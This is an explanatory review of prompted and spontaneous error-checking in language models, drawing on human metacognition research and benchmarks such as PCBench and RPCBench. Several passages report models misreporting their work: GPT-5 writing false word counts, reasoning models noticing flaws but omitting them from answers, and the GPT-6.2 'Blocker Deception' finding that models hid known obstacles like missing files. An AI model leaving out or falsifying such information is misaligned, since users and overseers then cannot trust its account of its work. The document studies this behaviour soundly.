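# Spontaneous and prompted self-monitoring in language models, and what human metacognition teaches about it

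## What is self-monitoring, and when is it spontaneous?

Self-monitoring means checking one's own work, during a task or just after it, and noticing when something has gone wrong. Psychologists study it in people as part of metacognition, the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Since about 2023, researchers have also studied it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models often miss mistakes that they can find when a user tells them to look.

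Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 10733 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that 10733 can be factored into 3 × 3577, which actually equals 10731. When asked in a new session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered no, so an inability to check divisibility by 3 cannot explain the original mistake. When the researchers repeated this with 1,500 questions about primes, US senators and flight connections, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made to support its wrong answers, and the older model behind ChatGPT rejected 67%.

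Those models are long out of date, but OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar case from a version of GPT-5 Thinking. A user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true count. When asked in a further message how well the letter met its instructions, the model reported that it had failed on the word counts. OpenAI had trained this version to make such reports honestly, so the case is weaker evidence about ordinary models. It still shows that a model can assess its work when asked, even if the work itself included no such assessment.

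Self-monitoring is spontaneous when neither the instructions nor the surrounding software calls for the checking, and prompted when an instruction, a question or an inserted cue triggers it. People show the same split. In one form, which developmental psychologists call a production deficiency, a child can carry out a strategy when told to but does not use it unprompted.

### Monitoring and control

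Much of the vocabulary comes from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a study of how people keep track of their own memories. It divides a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the task, such as searching memory for a name. The meta level directs the object level, using a simplified model of what it is doing. The object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow in the other direction, which can start an action, keep it going or stop it.

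When a student feels unsure about a page and rereads it, the feeling is monitoring and the rereading is control. Some monitoring comes before an answer. A quiz-show contestant who hits the buzzer before the answer has come to mind is acting on a feeling of knowing, a judgment of whether one will be able to answer. Retrospective confidence comes after an answer and is a judgment of whether it is right. The machine-learning literature sometimes uses psychology's terms differently. For instance, *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) uses "judgment of learning" for a model's assessment of an answer it has just produced, whereas in psychology it means a prediction of later recall.

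Monitoring and control can occur separately. Nelson and Narens sketched one mechanism that acts without any feedback, and a "spylike" one that has information about the system but no power over it. Control can also change while memory stays the same. Marijuana makes people give more wrong answers in recall tests without altering how much they recall correctly, which Nelson and Narens attributed to a change in the threshold for giving an answer. Having both monitoring and control doesn't guarantee a good result. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and a colleague, college students studied each item until they felt sure of recalling it, but then recalled only 49%. Their control worked as intended, but it relied on inaccurate monitoring.

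*LLMs Know When They Know* applies this framework to language models. The object level is the model's attempts at a problem, and the meta level is a set of self-assessments plus a learned rule that decides whether to stop, try again or combine several attempts. The researchers present this as a working translation of the framework and do not claim that models have human-like memory. Part of the meta level sits outside the model, in software that prompts the model for each assessment and acts on it. Such a system may check every answer even if the model never checks anything unprompted.

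Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tried to measure the link between monitoring and control in 20 models. After each answer, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw it. The score was the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. This is consistent with monitoring without control, as Cacioli says, but a model with no monitoring would also keep everything. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, including on four sets of tasks where it had scored 100%. All of this behavior was prompted, because a question followed every answer.

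The word "metacognition" is of limited help here. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of the term for models. It also found that many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Such a procedure can involve monitoring, control, both, or just a second attempt.

### How a model produces text

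A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses everything in its context, including the user's question and what it has written so far, to compute a probability for each possible next token. The chosen token then joins the context and influences all the later ones. In ordinary use the model can't delete what it has written. It can only add a correction later in the text, and the procedure has no separate step for deciding whether one is needed.

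On questions that take several steps to solve, GPT-4 gave a yes or no before any working about 96% of the time. In the prime-number case, once it had written "No", a coherent continuation had to defend that answer, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this led to the false factorization. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering sharply reduced the errors, but an early mistake in the reasoning could still cause later ones.

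In a chat product, the context resembles a transcript. Role labels mark each passage as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system (the standing instructions of whoever runs the product). These labels are just tags in the text, and the model has no other built-in record of who wrote what, so researchers can misattribute a passage by changing its label. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same false statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3", under the user's label in one condition and the model's own label in another, to test whether the label alone changes how likely the model is to correct it.

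This research often involves instruction-tuned models and reasoning models. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a text-predicting network further on example conversations, often with human ratings as well. It tends to answer straight away. A reasoning model has had additional training, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Words like "Wait" and "Hmm" are common in the training text for reasoning models, but Tsui found that they are rare in the example conversations used to train instruction-tuned models.

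A reasoning model's checks can appear in its reasoning, its answer, or both. GPT-5's reasoning for the letter included a remark that exact counts were hard to ensure and that an approximation would have to do, but the letter gave the false counts without this warning.

### Degrees of prompting

"Asked" and "unasked" are the ends of a scale. Cues differ in how much of the checking they do on the model's behalf.

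| Cue | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | The task alone | Nothing |
| Bare continuation cue | "Wait", added after the model's answer | An occasion to go on, with a hint of doubt |
| General instruction to check | "Check your answer for errors" | The aim of looking for an error |
| Question about one claim | "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" | The place to look |
| Error pointed out | "10733 is not divisible by 3" | The verdict as well as the place |

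The 87% figure for GPT-4 belongs near the bottom of this table because the researchers had already pulled the doubtful factor out of the explanation before asking GPT-4 anything. The result shows that GPT-4 could judge the claim, but not how often it would have found that claim in its own text if told only to check it, let alone if told nothing.

In borderline cases, whether a check is spontaneous depends on what triggered it. A check that follows the word "Wait" at the end of an answer is prompted if an experimenter typed the word, and spontaneous if the model generated it with no standing instruction to do so. An instruction in the system message counts as a prompt even though the user never sees it. Training does not count as a prompt. Similarly, a person who learned to proofread at school and now does it out of habit proofreads spontaneously.

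In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use a very clean design for comparing neighboring rows of the table. They built 1,200 flawed mathematics problems and gave each to the models twice, once as written and once with an added instruction to check the premises for errors. One problem gives the share of a library's books in German as 10%, then later as 20%. A model can pick one figure without comment and compute an answer, or it can report the contradiction. Because the flaw is in the user's text, this tests how models check input, which is closely related to self-monitoring but distinct from it.

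The scale leaves out timing, which may matter a good deal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. When an added line told the agents to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, fault detection rose by 0.6 percentage points in an instruction-tuned model and by 2.5 points in its reasoning counterpart. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. The paper suggests that judging a single output on request is easier than noticing an anomaly in the middle of a task while still carrying out a plan. It tested only one model family, so this explanation remains a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that a cue that works on a finished answer will also work during a long task.

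In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) concede another limit of prompts, which applies to OpenAI's own method. A model may confess honestly when someone asks the right question but leave out what nobody knew to ask about. To write a more specific prompt, a person must already suspect more about the problem.

### From noticing an error to telling the user

"Self-correction" covers several abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures detection (noticing that something is wrong), localization (finding where) and correction (replacing it with something right). GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model from DeepSeek. One plausible reason the Claude model could correct errors despite poor detection is that a model told to try again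 can redo the problem and reach the right answer without identifying a specific mistake.

Telling the user about a problem is a separate step from noticing it. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle faulty requests when nobody warns them, scores this step as "guidance", alongside detection, identification and correction. Li and colleagues found that some reasoning models noticed a contradiction in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so users couldn't tell from the answer that the model had noticed it.

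In Nelson and Narens's terms, detecting and localizing an error are monitoring, and correcting or reporting it is control. Asking a model about one claim removes the need to localize the error, and pointing out the error also removes the need to detect it, leaving only correction. Two studies can therefore both report that models "fix their mistakes when prompted" but have measured quite different abilities.

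### Sensitivity and criterion

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that a checker flags as wrong. A checker that flags every answer detects 100% of errors but is useless. Signal detection theory combines the two rates.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong answers give more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap. The checker flags an answer whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the distributions' spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates:

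d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For error checking, H is the share of wrong answers the checker flags, F is the share of right answers it flags, and z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A positive c means the checker is biased against flagging.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Without being told to check, it flags 8 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones. When told to check, it flags 14 wrong answers and 16 right ones.

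| | Unasked | Asked to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 20 wrong answers | 8 | 14 |
| Flags on the 80 right answers | 4 | 16 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | −0.253 | 0.524 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −0.842 |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.16 |

The instruction raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, but d′ hardly changes. The model tells right answers from wrong ones no better than before; it just flags answers on weaker evidence. The share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 67% to 47%, and the number of correct verdicts falls from 84 out of 100 to 78. Discrimination would have improved if the model had caught the same 14 errors with only 4 false alarms, which would have raised d′ to about 2.17.

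The extra flags may still be worth having. If a flag sends the answer to a person for a quick check, catching six more errors could easily justify twelve false alarms. But if the model replaces every answer it flags, it will turn some of those twelve right answers into wrong ones.

Such shifts also occur in models that check reasoning. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), including a record of an earlier audit and repair in the context made these models raise fewer false alarms. The researchers detected a shift in the criterion but no gain in discrimination, although an inspection of the flags that disappeared showed that the shift was useful in that setting. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a shift in the opposite direction. Over repeated rounds of self-checking, models flagged more of both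 their wrong and their right answers, and eventually changed correct answers to wrong ones.

Models with similar accuracy scores can make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it most of the time. A change that corrected one would make the other worse. Google's Gemma 3 27B is heavily biased toward approving its own trivia answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that it endorsed 98% of its right answers and also 68% of its wrong ones, with a d′ of 1.67.

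The theory assumes that shifting the criterion leaves d′ unchanged, which is only roughly true for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on judging whether texts were AI-written, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. Sensitivity also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, so a difference of that size between two prompts is weak evidence that either one improves discrimination. Small samples add further noise. With 20 wrong answers, as in the example above, each estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.35. Nelson and Narens used a rank correlation instead of d′ in their own work because they considered its assumptions about the shape of the distributions untestable in most memory experiments.

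When a checker gives graded confidence instead of a yes or no, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like d′, AUROC measures sensitivity without depending on any one threshold. If the theory's assumptions hold, the model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.84 before the instruction and 0.83 after it.

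Calibration, a separate property, is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is right 80 times in 100 and states 80% confidence every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one is badly overconfident about its errors, but a threshold at 97% would catch them all. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, objects to expected calibration error because it mixes the ability to tell right from wrong answers with a general tendency toward confidence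 or caution.

When a task is easy for a model, its errors may also be easy for it to spot, and some researchers correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. It measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, in the same units as d′ for the task itself, so meta-d′ can be divided by d′. According to Liu and colleagues, a ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence that went into the answer, and a ratio below 1 means that some of that evidence was lost. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information the answer did not use, as expected of second-order confidence, a signal partly independent of the one that produced the answer.

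## How many more errors do models catch when they are asked to look?

In an early study of snowballing hallucinations, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about each one separately. It is hard to tell from this figure how many more errors GPT-4 catches when asked, because the researchers had collected claims that it had already let stand, so the unasked rate was close to zero by selection. The 87% also covers only false claims, so a model that rejected most statements, true or false, would have done just as well.

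A better test gives a model the same errors twice, once with a request to check and once without, and includes error-free material both times. This produces a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each condition. The main benchmarks each provide only some of these four rates. Most also plant the errors in the user's request, where researchers can choose each error and know exactly where it is. Results from such tests may not carry over to errors in a model's own output.

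### The same problems with and without a request to check

PCBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark of mathematics problems, makes the paired comparison directly. It has 1,200 base problems, 100 for each combination of four error types and three difficulty levels. The easiest are grade-school word problems, the middle group is from Chinese college entrance exams, and the hardest are at olympiad level.

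| Error type | What the user's message contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory premise | Two statements that conflict | A school has twice as many boys as girls, and also three times as many |
| Contradictory inference | A statement that conflicts with what follows from the others | Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, and she used 182 yards |
| Flawed partial solution | A mistake in working that the model must continue | "100-60=30" in a calculation of how long a phone takes to charge |
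| Distracting question | A full solution with a mistake, and a question about something else | The solution uses 60% of a tree instead of 80%, and the user asks about the price per plank |

Each problem has three variants: a sound original, a flawed version, and the flawed version with the added instruction "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering" and a request to report any errors promptly. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each response pointed out the flaw. The table gives the percentage of flaws that each of the 15 models reported.

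| Model | Unasked | Asked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without extended reasoning* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.2 | 53.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7 | 70.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.8 | 61.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.6 | 59.9 | 39.3 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 | 33.6 |
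| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6 | 67.7 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 | 39.7 |
| o3-mini | 14.4 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 35.3 | 70.1 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 32.4 | 60.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 26.8 | 57.2 | 30.4 |

On average, the models reported 26% of the flaws unasked and 66% when asked. Asking helped every model, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's o4-mini came last when unasked and second when asked, so a low unasked rate is weak evidence that a model can't find the flaws.

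Without the instruction, reasoning and non-reasoning models both averaged about 26% or just below. The Qwen3 models give a cleaner comparison because users can switch their reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised the rate without the instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points and left the rate with the instruction flat or slightly lower. So reasoning seems to have a little of the instruction's effect, at least in that family. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, reported half as many flaws unasked as V3 did.

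When not asked to look for errors, DeepSeek-V3 reported about 48% of the flaws in the easiest problems and 29% in the hardest. Models did best on directly contradictory premises and worst on flawed partial solutions, though the low rate on partial solutions is partly due to the scoring. In one example, the user miscalculated 20% of $75 as $30. DeepSeek-V3 used the right figure, $15, and reached the right total without mentioning the mistake. The benchmark counted this as a failure because it scores what a model tells the user. The added instruction covers both looking for errors and reporting them, so either could explain the higher rates.

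### False alarms

PCBench never instructs models to check a sound problem, and none of its measures counts false alarms. It therefore can't show whether the instruction makes models better at telling flawed problems from sound ones or just more likely to report flaws.

The formulas for d′ and c show how many false alarms a change of criterion alone would cause. Suppose GPT-4o criticizes 0.5% of sound problems when nobody asks it to check. Its detection rate rose from 11.0% to 57.4% when it was asked, which is a shift of 1.41 standard deviations on the normal curve. If d′ stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would shift by the same amount, from 0.5% to about 12%. For o4-mini the shift is 2.40 standard deviations, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to about 43%. If both models started at 0.1% instead, the rates would rise to about 5% for GPT-4o and 25% for o4-mini.

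Attaching the instruction to the original problems would test these predictions. It would be surprising if o4-mini found fault with a quarter or more of them, so a lower criterion probably isn't the whole explanation for its gain. Even a higher d′ would not prove that the model had become better at noticing flaws. The d′ computed from its answers would also rise if it had noticed the flaws all along and the instruction only led it to report them.

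*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured false alarms by models that were not told to look for a problem. In each of its 4,623 test cases, the model acts as a recommendation assistant for films, news, local businesses, sports goods or books. It receives data about the user and the available items, along with a request that contains one planted flaw. For example, the user asks for an article that takes under three minutes to read, but the data has no reading times.

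The 11 models caught 51.5% of the flaws on average. Two older Llama models caught about 20%, while the other nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught between 54% and 60%. Three language models judged the responses, and human annotators agreed with their verdicts on detection in 95% of a sample of 500.

To measure false alarms, Chen and colleagues gave all 11 models 400 of the flawed requests and a sound version of each. The models criticized 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and caught 49.45% of the flaws in the flawed versions. If we treat the models as one checker, its discrimination (d′) is about 2.5 and its bias (c) is about 1.3, strongly against flagging. With the same d′ and no bias, the checker would catch about 90% of the flaws and wrongly criticize about 10% of the sound requests. An instruction to look for flaws could therefore greatly increase detection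 without improving discrimination. This estimate is rough because it pools different models and very different flaws, and Chen and colleagues did not test the models with such an instruction.

Models caught the flaw in 77% of requests that relied on unavailable information and 63% of those that contradicted themselves or the data, but in only 10% of those that left out something the model needed to know. Without this last group, the average rises from 51.5% to about 68%. Some of the misses in that group look like reasonable choices. One user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting, and says it must support their weight and their plates. One bench has a stated limit of 600 pounds and the other has none, so many shop assistants would recommend the first. Under the benchmark, the model should instead object that the user didn't say how much weight the bench must hold.

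Removing irrelevant data also helped. Across 400 cases, it raised a combined score for detecting, diagnosing and handling the flaws from 0.53 to 0.67 (out of 1). Models that aren't asked to check may therefore do worse in ordinary use, where the relevant fact is often one of many.

*Mis-prompt* includes false alarms in its scores but doesn't report them separately. It mixes faulty questions with an equal number of ordinary trivia questions and reports F1, which combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Without instructions to check, 13 models from 2024 averaged 47.0 out of 100 for detection. Claude 3.5 scored highest with 64.0, and GPT-4o scored 43.5. GPT-4o's score could mean that it caught 28% of the errors and raised no false alarms, or that it caught 31% and raised false alarms on a tenth of the sound questions.

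A checker that flagged every question would get an F1 of 67, higher than any of the 13 models, so a higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at telling sound questions from unsound ones. One worked example in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B from 42 to 73, only slightly above that baseline. Three examples raised it to 82, which flagging every question can't explain. But the sound questions came from a separate trivia collection, so the model may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart by style.

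Some of the errors in *Mis-prompt* hardly need reporting. One question begins "Whear can I find the histori", and most people would just answer it. GPT-4o scored 73 on factual errors but 6.5 on errors of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

### Noticed in the reasoning but missing from the answer

Some errors that models fail to report unasked do appear in their reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 worked on the yarn problem, its reasoning returned several times to the conflict between a quarter of a skein and 182 yards. It then dismissed the fraction as a distractor, and the answer gave a total of 364 yards without mentioning the conflict. In another problem, the number of students at a school doubles every month, but the problem uses only three doublings for the five months to the end of May. o4-mini's reasoning mentioned a possible mix-up, but its answer used three doublings without comment. Li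 and colleagues suggest that such omissions explain why o3-mini and o4-mini report so few errors unasked and so many when asked, but they present only individual cases and don't count how often this happens.

Response length gives some indirect support. On the easier problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 956 tokens for a sound problem and 2,590 for a flawed one, but only 1,014 for a flawed one when it was instructed to check. Seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less with the instruction, whereas all seven other models wrote more. Perhaps the reasoning models ran into the conflict even without the instruction and wrote at length trying to reconcile it, but with the instruction they could report it and stop.

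Chen and colleagues counted such omissions in seven models whose reasoning they could read. The reasoning identified the flaw in about 79% of responses, but only about 58% of the answers mentioned it, so 27% of the flaws identified in the reasoning never reached the user. That share was 73% for requests with missing information, where a model may have filled the gap with a sensible guess instead of mentioning it. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for the reasoning. Reasoning that considers many possible problems will sometimes include the real one by chance, so 79% may overstate how well the models recognized the flaws.

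More reasoning did not close this gap. In the 10% of each model's responses with the longest reasoning, the models identified 70% of the flaws in their reasoning but mentioned only 39% in their answers. The limit of 6,000 tokens per output may explain part of the gap. Reasoning typically used almost 4,900 tokens in this group, so some answers may have been cut short.

Current frontier models also leave out problems they know about. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, on two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Its overview, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the models as more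 likely to omit "known obstacles". This wording suggests that the models had detected the obstacles but did not report them to the user.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A Codex user may therefore be told about a missing file without asking, but the instructions still prompted that report. The same model in another company's software might not have these instructions. The lower omission rate also doesn't show whether the instructions make the model report obstacles that never existed.

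The results from Chen and colleagues allow a rough comparison between companies, although on a different task and with older models. GPT-5.5 left out 20% of the flaws that appeared in its reasoning, compared with 26% to 31% for six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. The GPT-5.5 figure is based on fewer responses, because its reasoning was available for only about three-quarters of cases. The comparison does not include Claude or Gemini.

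### Errors in the model's own output

A flawed request and a missing file both come from outside the model. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested errors in a model's own output by secretly altering answers while models were writing them. Each time a model wrote "the", software replaced it with another word, such as "scarf", before the model produced the next token. The model then had to continue from the altered text. The test combined 100 simple factual questions with 101 replacements, giving 10,100 trials for each of 19 models. All 19 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none was a frontier model.

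A panel of three language models, all among the 19 tested, judged the altered answers by majority vote. Without being asked to check their answers, the models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. In 62% to 97% of cases, the answer became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word. Some models corrected the error and carried on. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected it to Canberra.

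Models that did comment on the odd word usually gave a false explanation. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for writing "Rowboat" as if it were its own mistake, and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo in the user's question. Fewer than 0.1% of answers stated that one word had replaced another. That figure probably understates what the models could have reported, because the software also replaced "the" in their comments about the problem. Even a model that had worked out what was happening could not have named the missing word. One Qwen model ended up writing "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

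Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token it wrote. Surprisal rose after the replacements in all 19 models, but the models with the largest rises weren't the ones that flagged the odd word most often. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which flagged the word in 13% of answers, and a third as large in Qwen2.5-14B, which flagged it in 46%. An out-of-place word makes the following text harder to predict, so higher surprisal shows that the replacement affected the model but not that the model recognized an error.

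The flagging rates cover only altered answers, so there is no false-alarm rate. This matters less here than in PCBench, since a model with no reason to check will seldom complain about a word in a normal sentence, but it would matter a great deal if the models were asked whether their text had been altered. Cetoli avoided that question because earlier work had found that models tend to answer yes, which means they have a low criterion for reporting a change. Two other groups did ask it after tampering with models' reasoning, and according to Cetoli they found only modest detection rates.

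These results don't show that models are worse at catching their own errors than a user's. A stray "scarf" is a different kind of error from a wrong sum or a contradictory premise, and the models differ from those in PCBench. A fair comparison needs the same error in the model's own output and in the user's message, as in Tsui's tests with role labels.

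## How do people notice their own errors without being asked?

People who press the wrong key in a simple laboratory task usually know it at once, and many show annoyance. Rabbitt (1966) measured how quickly people corrected such errors. Participants responded to a continuous series of signals, choosing among four responses in one task and ten in two others. They corrected their errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made equivalent correct responses, and their next response after a correction was slower than usual.

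These corrections are too fast to be reactions to seeing an error. According to the review *Errors and Action Monitoring* (2020), they were faster than even the quickest ordinary responses, which people make when the same signal appears twice in a row. People must already have been preparing the right response when they made the error. In 1968, Rabbitt had participants respond to their errors either by making the response they should have made or by giving a single response that meant "error". They were slower and less accurate with the single response, even though it only required knowing that something had gone wrong.

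*The Neural Basis of Error Detection* (Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen, 2004) describes a 2002 experiment by Rabbitt in which young adults took about 250 ms to correct an error and about 700 ms to report one. Some corrections follow the error within 20 ms, and people make them even when told not to. So correction doesn't have to wait for detection. The process that does the task keeps running and produces a second, better response, perhaps before the meta level has registered the error.

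Reports are also easier to disrupt. Participants in the 2002 experiment reported 79% of their errors when they had a second to do so, but only 56% when the next stimulus appeared 150 ms after the error, even though they had been told to ignore it. Given enough time, people in Rabbitt's experiments reported 80% to 95% of their errors, and 7% to 9% of their reports were false alarms. Suppose people make errors on 5% of trials and report 90% of those errors, and 8% of their reports are false. They then wrongly report only about 0.4% of their correct responses. This gives a d′ of about 3.9, which is very good discrimination, though the task is very easy.

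The experimenter had asked for these reports, so the percentages measure prompted self-monitoring. Corrections that people make despite instructions not to are better evidence of spontaneous self-monitoring. People also slow down spontaneously after an error, although part of this slowing may occur because rare events are distracting.

### Two brain signals

When people make a wrong response, electrodes on the scalp record a sharp negative voltage called the error-related negativity, or ERN. It often starts slightly before the response and peaks within about 100 ms after it. It appears whether people respond with their hands, feet or eyes. Its most likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A slower positive wave, the error positivity or Pe, follows roughly 200 to 500 ms after the response and is strongest further back on the head.

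Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, tested which of these signals accompanies awareness of an error. Fifteen students had to look away from a circle that flashed on a screen, but they often looked toward it first because a flash attracts the eyes. A second after the flash, a cross marked where they should have been looking, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had first looked the wrong way.

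| | Noticed errors | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Average time to correct the error | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| ERN | Large | Large, with no reliable difference |
| Pe | Large | Much smaller |
| Response time on the next correct trial | 349 ms | 321 ms |

The students noticed only about 40% of their errors but corrected about 97%. They slowed down only after errors they had noticed. Their average response time for all correct trials was 323 ms. In a similar experiment, reported in *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task*, people noticed about half of their errors. They corrected 93% of the errors they hadn't noticed and 64% of those they had. People may be less likely to notice an error when they correct it quickly.

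This experiment is the main basis for the view that the brain registers errors people are unaware of. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (2013) calls this view the "prevailing dogma" of the preceding decade. But the students gave their judgments at least a second after the eye movement, so they may have briefly noticed some errors and then forgotten them. The unnoticed errors were also smaller movements, so awareness was not the only difference between them and the noticed errors. Later studies conflict on whether the ERN is larger for errors that people report, but they link the Pe to reporting much more consistently.

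The Pe is also larger when people have to report their errors, according to evidence cited by Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. Asking people to monitor themselves may therefore change how their brains process an error, as well as whether they mention it.

### Comparison, conflict and accumulated evidence

One explanation of the ERN is that the brain compares the response a person made with the one they intended. It identifies the actual response from a copy of the command sent to the muscles, and the intended response from the stimulus, which it continues to process after a hasty response. If the two differ, the brain produces an error signal.

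This explanation fits an experiment with hard-to-see letters that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe. The ERN was large after correct responses that participants were sure were wrong, and small after errors that they were sure were correct responses. We would expect this, because a comparison can only use the answer that the person believes is right.

The mismatch account's weak point is timing. A mismatch can arise only if the correct response is more active in the brain than the wrong one at the time of the comparison. But Yeung and colleagues point to recordings in which the error-related negativity (ERN) began before the error, while the correct response overtook the wrong one well after the error.

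Their own explanation needs no comparison with an intended response. It uses a simulation of a task in which people press one key if the middle letter of a string is H and another if it is S. In the string SHS, the outer letters favor the wrong key. The simulated network has one unit for each key, and the two units inhibit each other. Conflict is the product of their activations, scaled by the strength of the inhibition:

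conflict = w × a(H) × a(S)

Here w is the strength of the inhibition and each a is the activation of one unit. Conflict is zero if either unit is inactive. With w set to 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, whereas 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30.

An error starts when random noise and the outer letters push the wrong unit over the threshold for a key press. The network continues to process the string, and the middle letter's influence gradually grows, activating the correct unit while the wrong one is still active. Conflict rises and peaks 80 ms after the error, much like the ERN. If the correct unit also reaches the threshold, the network corrects itself. After a correct response, further processing strengthens the unit that produced it, so nearly all the conflict comes before the key press.

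Yeung and colleagues then tested whether conflict alone could reveal errors. They had a simple detector report an error whenever conflict after the response passed a set level. In a simulation that favored accuracy over speed, one setting caught 75% of errors and raised false alarms on 4.5% of correct responses. Because the network made only 90 errors in 1,000 trials, the detector gave about 68 correct reports and 41 false ones. Waiting about 100 ms before measuring the conflict greatly reduced the false reports, because by then the conflict left over from correct responses had died away. The detector then caught 95% of errors, and less than 3% of its reports were false.

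This is about as good as people were in Rabbitt's experiments. It shows that a system can detect errors without a separate component that has the right answer but, as Yeung and colleagues acknowledge, not that people detect them this way. The explanation also accounts for the ERN after unnoticed eye-movement errors, because people corrected nearly all of them and a correction puts two responses in conflict.

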